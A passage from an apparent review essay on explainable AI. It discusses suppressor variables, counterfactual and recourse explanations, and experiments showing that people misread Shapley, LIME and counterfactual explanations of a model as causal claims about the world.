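where N is noise that is independent of Y. The predictor f = X1 − X2 recovers Y exactly. X2 matters a great deal to the model, yet anyone who knew only X2 would know nothing about Y.

Martin and Haufe describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, diabetes adds 40 to the reading and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4. By their formula, a patient with a reading of 125 almost certainly has diabetes if they have eaten nothing, but has only about a 4% chance of having it if they have eaten 60 grams of carbohydrate, because the breakfast accounts for most of the excess. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, and a reader could conclude that eating one protects against diabetes.

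Better sampling doesn't solve this. In the simple version, suppose Y and N have variance 1 and a patient has X1 = 1 and X2 = 1, so that breakfast explains all of the raised reading. The scores for the reading and the breakfast are (1, −1) with independent sampling, (1/4, −1/4) with conditional sampling and (1/2, −1/2) with causal sampling of the prediction. Causal sampling of the real outcome gives (0, 0), since neither the reading nor the breakfast causes diabetes. Those scores are correct but of little use to a doctor who wants to know which of the two is a sign of diabetes.

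Martin and Haufe propose a compromise that sets the other inputs by intervention but only observes the one being scored. For this patient, the scores are (1/4, 0). They no longer add up to the prediction, and computing them requires knowing the causal structure. The score of 1/4 also doesn't mean that the reading is a cause of the illness, since lowering someone's blood sugar for the test would not cure them.

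Other popular methods have the same problem as Shapley values. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that a range of these methods give in a two-input problem of this kind. Most give the suppressor a non-zero score, though one that measures how each input varies together with the output gives it zero. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that a method should give an input a significant score only if the input is statistically associated with the outcome, a condition they call the statistical association property.

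This requirement is reasonable for anyone who wants to learn about diabetes, but wrong for someone auditing the program, who needs to know that raising the breakfast entry by 1 lowers f by 1. However, even a statement about the output can turn out to be false when someone acts on it. Haufe and colleagues point out, for an equivalent case, that changing the suppressor in the real world would not change the output. A patient who ate more would raise both X1 and X2, and f would stay the same.

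Suppressors also undermine the check Ribeiro and colleagues intended LIME for. Breakfast is not a symptom of diabetes, so a doctor might reject the model for using it, even though leaving it out would make its predictions worse.

### From a model to associations, and from associations to causes

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about its subject. An auditor checks the model against facts or standards she already has. A scientist wants to learn something from the model that she does not yet know, so she has to trust it, and should do so only after several rounds of auditing. They then set out five steps by which she can draw conclusions about associations:

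1. She states her question as a precise quantity, such as average pay at each level of rent, E[Y | R].
2. She shows that the best possible predictor would settle the question, given some knowledge of how the inputs are distributed. People who pay rent R have average schooling R/3, so averaging f over such people gives R/3 + R/2 = 5R/6, which is the correct answer.
3. She makes sure the calculation is continuous, so that a model close to the best one gives an answer close to the right one.
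4. She carries it out on realistic data. If she averaged over everyone's schooling, she would get 0.5R, which answers a different question.
5. She estimates how far the answer could be wrong, both because her model is not the best possible one and because her data are limited.

Freiesleben and colleagues apply the steps to Portuguese school records, asking how pupils' mathematics grades vary with their grades in Portuguese. The estimate from a neural network is fairly precise for pupils with Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but the uncertainty is large outside that range, where there are few pupils. A chart of the model's behaviour that left out the uncertainty would look equally reliable at every grade.

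These steps lead only to associations. Neither more data nor a closer study of f would be enough to get from there to causes, as a change to the example shows. Suppose that R is the seniority of a person's job instead of their rent. Schooling gets people into senior jobs, and senior jobs pay more:

R = 2C + A

Y = C + 0.5R + B

where A and B are independent noise with variances 2 and 0.5. The company's records would have exactly the same distribution as before, and the best predictor would again be C + 0.5R. But now a promotion that raised R by 2 would raise pay by 1. The same model, fitted to statistically identical records, describes an input that affects pay in one case and an input that does nothing to it in the other. To tell them apart, one has to know something the records don't contain, such as that people usually choose a flat after they know their salary.

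Freiesleben and colleagues describe three situations in which a predictive model can still be used to learn about causes. In the simplest, the inputs are not causally connected to one another and all of them cause the outcome, so causal statements about the model are also true of the world. Rent violates both conditions.

In the second, the analyst knows enough about the causal structure to choose the right inputs to hold fixed. Under Pearl's backdoor criterion, these inputs must block every non-causal connection between the supposed cause and the outcome, and the supposed cause must not affect any of them. Schooling affects rent, so anyone estimating the effect of schooling must leave rent out. Predictor 2C did so, and therefore had the right coefficient even though its predictions were less accurate.

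The third approach is to train the model partly on cases where somebody intervened, using methods that keep it accurate under interventions. If a housing lottery had set the rent of enough people in the records, and the model had to predict their pay too, it could no longer rely on rent as it did before.

### Advice that changes the decision and advice that changes the outcome

Applicants rejected by a bank often want advice on how to get a better decision, which researchers call recourse. Suppose the bank uses f to estimate pay and lends to anyone whose estimate is at least 1. An applicant with average schooling and average rent has C = 0 and R = 0, so her estimate is 0.

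She could raise her rent by 2. Her estimate would reach 1 and she would get the loan, but her pay would stay the same. Or she could raise her schooling by 0.5. That would raise her pay by 1, which would raise her rent by 1, so her estimate would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. She would get the loan and also earn more.

A counterfactual explanation points her towards a more expensive flat. The search holds the other entry fixed, so it finds that she would need either 1 more unit of schooling, which is twice what she really needs, or 2 more units of rent. Rent varies about 2.45 times as much as schooling here. On the scaled distance that Wachter and colleagues suggest, 2 units of rent therefore count as a change of about 0.82 and 1 unit of schooling as a change of 1, so the change in rent is the nearest counterfactual.

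Karimi and colleagues correct the mistake about effort by treating advice as an intervention and counting its effects on other inputs. In their example, a bank lends if an applicant's salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved. According to a counterfactual explanation, she would need to earn $100,000 or have $30,000 saved. But if people in her position save 30% of their salary, a rise to $85,000 would add $3,000 to her savings, and the two increases together would be enough.

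Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that fails. Rice farmers might learn that their predicted yield would be higher if their paddy were at a greater altitude. But a higher paddy would also be colder, so the prediction might not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the inputs a counterfactual explanation lists is guaranteed to work in general only if those inputs don't affect any others. They propose searching instead for the set of actions that would change the decision with the least effort, taking into account how those actions affect other inputs.

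For the applicant with average schooling, this search would find that 0.5 units of schooling are enough, but it might not recommend them. If a unit of schooling costs her more than four times as much as a unit of rent, which seems likely, moving house is still the cheapest way to change the decision. The search accounts for causal relations among the inputs, but it still aims to change the output of f.

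König and colleagues therefore target the real outcome. Their method looks for the action that takes the least effort while making a good outcome sufficiently probable, so it considers only causes of that outcome. Suppose the bank counts pay of at least 1 as a good outcome. The probability that the applicant already earns that much is about 8%. Renting a more expensive flat leaves it at 8%, even though the probability was 50% for people in the company's records whose entries match her new ones. Half a unit of extra schooling raises her probability to 50%, and a whole unit raises it to 92%.

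Calculating the 92% requires knowing the equations, which are used to estimate her value of U from her present rent. Someone who knew only which variables affect which would have to use the average for everyone who gets that much schooling, and would get 84%.

The bank also has reasons to prefer this kind of advice. If it promises to honour advice about rent, it commits to lending to people it has misjudged, but without a promise, applicants may pay for better flats and still be refused. Suppose half of people raised their rent by 2, whatever they earned, and the company fitted a new linear model to the resulting records. The estimate for an applicant with average schooling and a rent of 2 would fall from 1 to 1/3. The bank could avoid the problem by ignoring rent, but its estimates would then be less accurate for everyone who hadn't moved in order to pass.

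In simulations and tests on partly simulated data, König and colleagues found that their method, unlike the earlier methods, led to both better outcomes and favourable decisions. This holds when the method is given correct causal knowledge. If someone mistakenly entered rent as a cause of pay, the method could recommend the penthouse and give it a high probability of success.

König and colleagues also distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, and contesting requires an explanation that is faithful to the model. "Half a unit more schooling would raise your pay and get you the loan" is good advice, but it doesn't reveal that the bank counted the applicant's rent. If she mistook the advice for the reason she was refused, she would be making the world-to-model misreading and wouldn't think to object to the use of her rent. To object, she needs the coefficient of 0.5 and whatever reasons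 the law requires the bank to give her, even though the coefficient is useless as advice.

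## Experiments on counterfactual explanations and causal beliefs

The example of Tom and his penthouse comes from experiments by Tešić and Hahn, who tested whether people who read true statements about a system's prediction change their minds about what determines salaries. That change would be the model-to-world misreading. They ran two experiments with 364 people recruited online in the UK and Ireland.

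### Advice for Tom

All the participants read that their good friend Tom wanted to raise his salary and had asked them for advice. In the first experiment, 30 of the 93 participants read nothing about AI. Another 31 read that they had found an AI system while looking for ways to help Tom, and that it predicted a salary below £30,000 for him. The other 32 read the same and also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor the system used. For example, they read that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant.

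Of the nine factors, some plausibly raise pay (an advanced degree, working in a different sector), some have no obvious connection with it (a smart watch, an office plant), and some are more likely to result from high pay (expensive clothes, a penthouse). The others were hours of sleep, expensive haircuts and frequent skiing. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect employees with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom in the hope of raising his salary. They also rated their confidence in the first answer.

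The question about employees concerns observation, or P(Y | X), and the question about Tom concerns intervention, or P(Y | do(X)). Someone who understands that living in a penthouse is a sign of high pay, not a cause of it, should rate the first high and the second low. If explanations only persuaded people that the factors predict pay well, both ratings should rise. A rise in the second rating alone would suggest a change in causal beliefs.

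The table gives the p-values for the main comparisons, except those with the groups in the second experiment that also read a warning. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Comparison | Does the factor predict salary? | Would you recommend it to Tom? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no AI and prediction | .03 | .74 |
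| Experiment 1: prediction and prediction with explanation | .36 | below .001 |
| Experiment 2: no AI and prediction | .001 | below .001 |
| Experiment 2: prediction and prediction with explanation | .31 | .02 |

In both experiments, people who read the explanations were more willing to recommend acting on the factors than people who read only the prediction, but they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed people's beliefs about causes.

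The explanations did not significantly change recommendations about the degree and the sector (p = .12 for the two together). People who had read nothing about AI already recommended these strongly, which left little room for a rise on a scale that stops at 100. The effect came from the other seven factors. Recommendations for the smart watch and the office plant rose too, although they stayed low in every group.

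The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn report an effect size (η²) of 0.03 for the first experiment, so a participant's group accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. They considered the experiment underpowered and recruited 271 people for the second one.

That figure also points to a weakness in the analysis. The usual formula gives 0.03 if each of the 837 ratings (93 people times nine factors) counts as a separate observation, but about 0.28 if each person counts once. The tests therefore seem to have treated nine answers from one person as if they came from nine people. Someone who rates one recommendation generously probably rates the others generously too, so the p-values may be too low. Tešić and Hahn had first fitted models that allowed for this, but dropped them because the ratings were too skewed. A simple check would be to average each person's ratings before comparing the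 groups, and the data are public. A new and larger set of participants showed the same pattern, which is better evidence than any single p-value.

### A warning about correlation

In the second experiment, about half of the participants also read a warning. For participants who saw explanations, it stated that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salary does not necessarily cause it, and that the explanations were about the correlations. Participants read the warning on a separate page and saw a reminder before they answered.

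Among people who read the explanations, those who also read the warning gave lower recommendations (p = .01). Their ratings were no longer significantly different from those of people who had read only the prediction, but were still higher than those of people who had read nothing about AI. In this experiment the prediction alone had already raised recommendations, and the warning removed roughly what the explanations had added. The warning made no significant difference to people who had read only the prediction (p = .39). Tešić and Hahn did not test directly whether the warning worked better on one group than on the other, and this difference in significance does not establish that it did.

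Recommendations fell for almost all of the nine factors, which suggests that the warning made people more cautious in general and may not have helped them distinguish the degree from the penthouse. General caution does little harm when most of the listed factors are bad advice, but with a list of real causes it would put people off things that work. *Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology* reports that students fairly often conclude that a correlational study rules out a causal relationship, and suggests that the slogan may be part of the reason, because people can easily hear it as "correlation means no causation". Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because the experimenters had just effectively told them which answer was right.

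Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested a more specific correction in *Explanation Navigator*. They first interviewed nine people about explanations of a decision on a credit card limit. The participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but when they wanted information it didn't contain, they often made up an answer from assumptions about how the explanation worked, without noticing. Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct this. The researchers then built a chat program that points out when an explanation cannot support a conclusion, says why, and supplies a different explanation that can answer the question. In an online study with 316 people, the program made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The study used feature attributions and charts of how a prediction varies with one input, so it is not yet known whether the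 approach would help people reading counterfactual explanations, such as the one about Tom's penthouse.

### Why "if" suggests "because"

Tešić and Hahn explain their result using research by the psychologist Ruth Byrne and others, which shows that people regularly use counterfactuals to express causes. In one experiment, participants read about a runner who took a painkiller that caused fatigue and then lost a race. They were more willing to say that the painkiller caused the loss if she could have taken one without side effects than if the alternative would also have tired her.

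People also infer causes from counterfactuals. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) describes evidence that people who hear "I would have got high marks if I had had extra time" become more inclined to think that the lack of time caused the low marks. In the paper's theory, a counterfactual makes people think of both the actual situation and the imagined one from the start, whereas a sentence with "because" initially makes them think only of the actual one. In eye-tracking studies that support this theory, people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both situations, while people who hear a causal statement look only at the picture of the actual one.

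If this is right, someone reading the penthouse sentence imagines Tom as he is and Tom living in a penthouse with a good salary. The words "the AI system would have predicted" are hard to picture, so readers may leave them out of what they imagine.

However, the experiments on Tom can't show that the counterfactual form was responsible, because the people who got explanations also got more information. Those who read only the prediction learned that they did not know how important each factor was to the system, while those who read the explanations learned that each factor on its own would have been enough to change the prediction, and in which direction. A feature attribution might have had the same effect. Testing this would require another group that gets the same information in a different form.

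Other wordings can suggest causes. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, gave people sentences about invented things, such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben", and asked which was more likely to cause the other. For statements about increased risk, 87% of the answers named the first thing as the cause. Because the things were invented, participants can only have inferred this from the sentence. A further study let participants answer that a third factor caused both. Most still said that one caused the other when the sentence mentioned a risk or a probability. When it said only that the two were "associated", most chose the third factor, but 47% still thought that one caused the other. Careful wording about correlations may therefore not be enough to stop people from inferring causes, and a warning probably has to deny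 the causal reading outright, as Tešić and Hahn's did.

### Preferring an explanation without learning more from it

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested whether counterfactual explanations help people understand the system itself. They used a simulated app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on the person's sex, weight, number of drinks, time spent drinking and whether they have eaten. The 127 participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group saw a causal explanation, for example that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The rest saw only the app's answer. All participants then judged 40 new cases without any help.

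Over both parts, participants agreed with the app in 63.6% of cases with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% with neither, where guessing would give about 50%. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was significant. Yet on a trust scale from 8 to 40, the counterfactual group gave the app an average of 26.2 and the causal group 20.2. The counterfactual group was also more satisfied with its explanations. Warren and colleagues worry that an explanation could make people feel better about a system without giving them more insight into it.

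Celar and Byrne followed this up in four experiments with 731 people. Participants saw 16 cases with explanations and then judged 16 new ones. In the first experiment, they rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. In the second, they said whether they themselves would drive, and those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often.

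That advantage was uneven across the 16 cases, with counterfactuals doing clearly better on eight and causal explanations on six. Counterfactuals helped when the person was under the limit, and causal explanations helped when the person was over it. Celar and Byrne suggest that this is because the explanations that helped mention being over the limit, and people pay attention to danger. If so, mentioning a bad outcome may matter more than whether the explanation uses "if" or "because".

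None of these experiments tests whether people misread an explanation of a model as an explanation of the world. Their explanations state that John would have been under the limit, without saying that this is the app's judgment. The omission does no harm here because drinking less does lower blood alcohol, and the app uses a standard formula that approximates this effect. Someone who reads the explanation as a fact about alcohol will be right. By contrast, Tešić and Hahn's sentences all mention that the AI system would have predicted something, and people still drew conclusions about the actual salary.

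Celar and Byrne also relabelled the same cases as an unfamiliar problem, in which an app decides whether a chemical is safe to handle from its pH and four other properties. Participants did worse on this version, agreeing with the app 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 63% to 66% for alcohol. In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. Agreement with the app then fell to 42% or 43% for alcohol and stayed close to chance for chemicals, at 52% or 53%. People thought the reversed explanations were less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, where they could not have known that anything was wrong.

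The alcohol result is striking because half of these participants were asked to predict the app's decisions, not the truth. They tended to expect the app to agree with what they knew about drinking, even though they had just seen it get 16 cases wrong. This is close to the world-to-model misreading, because they used their knowledge of Y to answer a question about f. Knowing the subject helped people notice that an explanation was false, but it also made it harder for them to learn how the system behaved.

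Later studies disagree about the benefits of counterfactual explanations. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found, in an unplanned analysis, that they increased people's reliance on correct predictions and reduced mental effort. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature scores, ordinary counterfactuals, counterfactuals that give a range of values, and no explanation, and did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found for ordinary counterfactuals. In the five experiments in Dai's *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants faced risky choices in which most people favour one option. They switched to the other option when an AI system proposed it and supported it with a counterfactual explanation. Counterfactuals can therefore change people's decisions, which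 fits the rise in recommendations to Tom.

There seems to be no independent replication of Tešić and Hahn's experiments, and no version with experts or in an unfamiliar field. They expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar fields, since explanations raised recommendations even for factors that people thought were barely related to pay. Celar and Byrne's chemical experiments make this plausible, because people who know nothing about a subject can't recognise an absurd explanation. But those experiments measured agreement and helpfulness, not beliefs about chemicals.

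### Whether the participants were wrong

A recommendation is an indirect measure of a causal belief. An office plant costs so little that someone who thinks there is a 2% chance it would help Tom might still recommend it. Tešić and Hahn sometimes asked participants to assume that Tom had the time and money, so that they would not weigh these against the benefits. But the less time and money an action takes, the smaller the chance of success that justifies it, so a slight change in belief could produce a sizeable change in the recommendation. A more direct question would have been how likely Tom's pay was to rise if he bought the plant and changed nothing else. Participants also answered straight after reading each explanation, so the ratings do not show whether any belief lasted, though experiments on feature attributions offer some evidence about how long such beliefs last.

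Participants were also arguably right to change their minds. They had no reason to assume that the predictions were worthless, even though the system was fictional and Tešić and Hahn had invented the factors. If a system that predicts pay uses a factor, the factor is probably associated with pay, and some associated factors are causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tom's friend thinks there is a 2% chance that office plants raise pay, an 8% chance that they are associated with pay for some other reason, and a 90% chance that they are unrelated to it. Suppose also that a system would have a 50% chance of using plants if they were related to pay in either way, and a 5% chance if they were unrelated. When the friend learns that the system uses plants, he or she should raise the first probability from 2% to about 11%, and should therefore become a little more willing to recommend a plant.

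This argument explains well why, in the second experiment, people who learned that the system used the factors became more willing to recommend them, even without explanations. It explains less well why the explanations raised that willingness further. In the calculation, the probability that plants are related to pay at all rises from 10% to about 53%, much more than the probability that they affect pay, because any evidence that they are a cause comes through evidence that they are associated. If people had reasoned this way about the explanations, they should also have rated the factors as better predictors of salary. Tešić and Hahn detected no such rise, but the groups were small enough to hide a modest one.

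A better defence starts from how people normally talk to each other. Suppose Tom asks a careers adviser how to earn more, and she says she would have guessed a higher salary for him if he had a master's degree. He would take this as a suggestion to get one, because she knows what he wants and would have no reason to mention the degree if it were no use to him. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that a theory of explanation should start from what a speaker is doing when she explains something to a listener. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, found that people can work out how causes are connected from which cause a speaker chose to mention, provided they know how normal that cause was. Nam, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Show and Tell*, treat explanations as a third way of learning how the world works, alongside observation and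 intervention.

In Tešić and Hahn's story, the participant wants to help a friend, Tom, get a higher salary, and the system gives nine sentences about what would have been different. The story invites participants to assume, reasonably but falsely, that these sentences are meant to be useful. A program that searches for counterfactuals takes no account of what Tom wants or what would raise his pay. On this view, much of the responsibility lies with whoever shows the program's output to someone who has asked for advice.

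The defence has limits. If the careers adviser had said the same thing about a penthouse, Tom would have assumed that she was joking, and participants could likewise have concluded from the office plant that the system was not offering advice. They also read that the explanations described why the system made its prediction. Still, the defence could be tested by having one group read the nine sentences to find ways to raise Tom's pay, and another read them to check whether the system treats people fairly. Both groups would then say what they would recommend to Tom. If the second group were less willing to recommend the penthouse, then people's assumptions about the purpose of an explanation would be part of the reason they recommend it, since both groups would have read the same sentences.

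## Experiments on feature attributions and beliefs about the world

Tešić and Hahn did not test whether people's new causal beliefs lasted. Later experiments with LIME and SHAP scores tested what people still believe once the explanations are gone. They also showed that people can misread a score in other ways besides reading it as causal.

Suppose a system predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the score for the borrower's competitiveness is strongly negative. A lender could draw any of these conclusions:

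| Conclusion | What would make it right |
|---|---|
| Competitive people repay less often | The model predicts well, and the score reflects an association between competitiveness and repayment |
| This borrower is a worse risk than the prediction suggests | The model has underrated competitiveness, since its score is already part of the prediction |
| Borrowers would repay more often if they became less competitive | Competitiveness affects repayment |
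| Competitive people in another country repay less often too | The same association exists there |
| An even more competitive borrower would have got a lower prediction | The output falls when someone raises that entry |
| The model relies heavily on competitiveness for everyone | Tests on many borrowers give the same result |

A lender can reasonably learn from a model's explanation that competitive people repay less often, because a model fitted to a thousand records may capture a pattern the lender didn't know about. But a lender who concludes that changing a borrower's personality would improve repayment mistakes an explanation of the model for an explanation of reality. Marking the borrower down again for a trait the model has already counted is a weighting error, which a lender could make without any view about causes. A lender who is wrong about how the model treats other borrowers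 has made a mistake about the model, but perhaps not about borrowers.

### Lending to strangers

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, recruited 607 laypeople for an investment game. In each round, a player had 10 units of money and could keep them or invest them with a borrower. A player who invested ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. Players saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how patient, competitive and agreeable they were and whether they had older siblings.

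Players first made 10 decisions alone. They then made 20 with the help of an AI system that predicted whether each borrower would repay. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw LIME scores as coloured bars. Finally, both groups decided about the first 10 borrowers again without help, and nobody told them these were the same people. Players got no feedback during the experiment.

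Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly each trait influenced players' decisions to invest. According to the LIME scores, the system relied mostly on competitiveness, which counted against a borrower, and patience, which counted in the borrower's favour. While players could see the scores, the weight they gave to competitiveness rose by 240% and to patience by 94.6% as a result, while the weight they gave to agreeableness fell by 44.7%. Players had relied most on agreeableness, which made almost no difference to the system's predictions.

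After the scores disappeared, the weight on competitiveness stayed 148.6% higher and the weight on patience stayed 59.4% higher. Players went back to relying on agreeableness about as much as before. Predictions without scores had no significant lasting effect on any of the weights.

The explanations also made people's decisions worse. Before getting help, the two groups chose the more profitable option about equally often (60.3% and 60.7% of the time). With help, players who saw only predictions chose it 63.1% of the time, while those who also saw scores did so 57.5% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were 62.7% and 56.5%.

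Much of the loss came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that one of them would repay, players who saw the scores refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players who saw only the prediction. Nearly all of those refusals must have been mistakes, because the two groups were right 53.5% and 78.9% of the time in these cases, almost exactly as often as they invested.

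An invented example shows how the scores could lead someone to do this. Suppose the average predicted chance of repayment is 0.75. For one borrower, competitiveness contributes −0.25 and everything else +0.20, so the prediction is 0.70. Investing then returns 0.70 × 20 = 14 units on average, which is better than keeping 10. A player who notices the −0.25 and subtracts it again arrives at 0.45, expects only 9 units and keeps the money.

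The players' belief that competitive people are less likely to repay was also doubtful, even as a correlation. The most competitive borrowers repaid 77.4% of the time and the others 79.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. A model can still give competitiveness a large negative score, either because the model is inaccurate or because competitiveness is a suppressor, like breakfast in the diabetes example. Players were wary of these borrowers from the start and became more so after seeing the scores.

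However, the loss of accuracy is a less firm result than the lasting change in the weights, because it depends on how many borrowers repaid in the game. Nearly four in five did, so a player who invested every time would have done better than both groups and the system, which was right about 69.3% of the time. Anything that makes people more cautious will lower accuracy under those conditions, but the same caution might have helped if most borrowers had kept the money.

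The experiment therefore shows that people gave one factor too much weight and continued to do so. It can't show whether they thought competitiveness makes people keep money that isn't theirs, because players choosing a borrower only need to guess who will repay. For that, a trait that merely correlates with repayment is as useful as one that affects it.

### Property experts in an unfamiliar market

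The second study tested 153 people who had worked in the German property industry for almost 14 years on average. They estimated the asking price per square metre of flats that differed in only three respects: whether the flat was in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether it had a balcony, and what share of the district voted for the Greens. They priced eight flats with no help, with an AI system's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros. Before and after this task, they used sliders to set how many euros they thought each of the three attributes contributed to the price.

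The experts moved their sliders by an average of €166 without help, €165 with predictions alone and €299 with SHAP values. Bauer and colleagues treat each later belief as a weighted average of the earlier belief and the SHAP value. By that calculation, the explanations shifted about 25 percentage points of weight from the experts' own beliefs to the SHAP values. For example, an expert who would otherwise have kept an estimate of €100 for a balcony would move to about €200 after seeing a SHAP value of €500.

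The experts used the sliders to report their beliefs about prices, while the SHAP values described the model's predictions, so the experts had used information about the model to revise their beliefs about the market. This could have been sensible, since the model had been trained on 4,975 listings and accounted for 72% of the variation in the prices of flats it had not seen before. But the study mainly measured how much the experts' beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate.

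Experts moved about 50% further towards a SHAP value if it had the same sign as their earlier belief. When they were confident in that belief, they gave about three times as much weight to a SHAP value that agreed with it as to one that disagreed. When they were less confident, the difference was not significant. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because someone updating by Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight either way.

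That conclusion seems hasty, because an expert who is sure that balconies raise prices, and who sees a system count one against a flat, has learned something about the system as well as about balconies and may reasonably trust the system less. Whatever the reason, explanations had the least effect on people's firmest beliefs, much as they failed to change the laypeople's belief about agreeableness. SHAP values are therefore unlikely to correct an overseer's confident but mistaken belief.

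Finally, each expert priced one flat in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The system's data contained no flats from Chemnitz, and the experts had no help. Their average estimates per square metre depended on which help they had had earlier:

| Green vote in the district | No help | Predictions only | Predictions and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
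| Low | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values were about +€652 for a high Green vote and −€613 for a low one, a difference of €1,265. Experts who had seen these values estimated a difference of €2,952 in Chemnitz, even though they thought flats there were much cheaper. They applied what they had learned more strongly in Chemnitz, although nobody had shown that it was true there.

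These averages are rough. With three groups and at least two versions of the flat, each average comes from about 25 people or fewer. The result for districts with a high Green vote is significant only at the 10% level, and experts who had seen SHAP values were not significantly less accurate about Chemnitz than the others. The study is good evidence that people carry a belief from one market to another, but it does not show that this made their estimates worse.

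It also does not show that the experts read the SHAP values as causal effects, because "contribution to the price" can mean two things. An expert who sets the slider for the Green vote to +€600 may think that flats in districts with more Green voters cost more, perhaps because well-paid graduates live there, or that prices would rise if more Green voters moved in. The association is enough for pricing a flat, but an owner deciding whether to build a balcony needs the causal effect and could easily mistake the slider's value for it.

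### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small et al., 2025) tested whether people notice when an explanation can't answer a question. The 200 participants lived in the UK, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of a model that predicted disease risk from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI). The models were simple enough to guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused wrong answers.

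Each participant saw four types of explanation:

- Feature importance was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall.
- A decision surface was a map of how one person's prediction would change as two measurements varied.
- A counterfactual stated, for example, that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30.
- Model architecture was the model itself, shown as a formula or a decision tree.

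For each type of explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed that glucose was the most important measurement. It did not show whether a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because its bars gave only the size of each measurement's influence, not its direction. The decision surface and the counterfactual each involved glucose and BMI, but neither showed that these were the two most influential measurements.

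| Explanation | Correct about what it settled | Recognised what it left open | Drew an unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% | about 80% |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% | about 76% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | 61% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% | about 73% |

The approximate figures come from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report. Random guessing would have identified an open question a third of the time, so people did worse than chance on three of the four types. They chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four. This may partly be a habit from school, where test questions usually have answers.

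Xuan and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more it misleads. The statements differed between explanation types, and only the counterfactual stood out clearly from the others on statements the explanations left open. People also found counterfactuals hard to understand. If some chose "cannot infer" because they were confused, this would have lowered their score on the statement the counterfactual settled and raised it on the one it left open. People who did well on the settled statements were not significantly better or worse on the open ones.

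The results on confidence are more worrying for anyone who relies on overseers to know their own limits. When an explanation settled a statement, people who judged the statement correctly were more confident than those who misjudged it, for all four types. When the explanation left the statement open, the pattern reversed. For feature importance and model architecture, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who saw that they couldn't draw one.

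These are mistakes about the model, since the statements concerned predicted risk and the model's result for a person. But some participants may have made them by relying on what they knew about the world. A high BMI is associated with diabetes, so a person could easily have used this to infer the direction of the effect, which the bar chart didn't show. That would be close to the world-to-model misreading, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a guess that a long bar means a higher risk.

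Interviews better show how people fill such gaps. Before building the Explanation Navigator, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people about a credit card limit. Four of them thought the sign and size of a SHAP score indicated what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that the features with negative scores must have had low values, so the applicant needed to raise them.

The example of Ann shows why this doesn't work. The program predicted her pay as C + 0.5R, and with independent sampling her rent of 2 had a score of 1. Raising the rent entry by 1 would add only 0.5 to the prediction, because in a formula like this the score is the coefficient multiplied by the distance from the average. The direction can be wrong too. If a bank's formula subtracts points for debt, an applicant with large debts gets a negative score for them, and more debt would lower the prediction. *Local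 Additive Feature Attribution* reports that published papers have also claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its score, so laypeople are not the only ones who make this mistake.

In the online test of the Navigator chat program, people who had seen SHAP scores without its help recognised 28.7% of the questions that the scores could not answer. This rose to 65.7% for people who had used the full program and 49.7% for those who had used a version that only pointed out the limits of the scores. Participants could not use the program during the test, so those who had used it earlier had learned something general about the scores.

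More accurate scores would not be enough to prevent these errors. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation must reflect the model correctly and must also help people understand the model better. The participants who saw the bar chart had an explanation that met the first condition perfectly.

### From a few loans to the whole model

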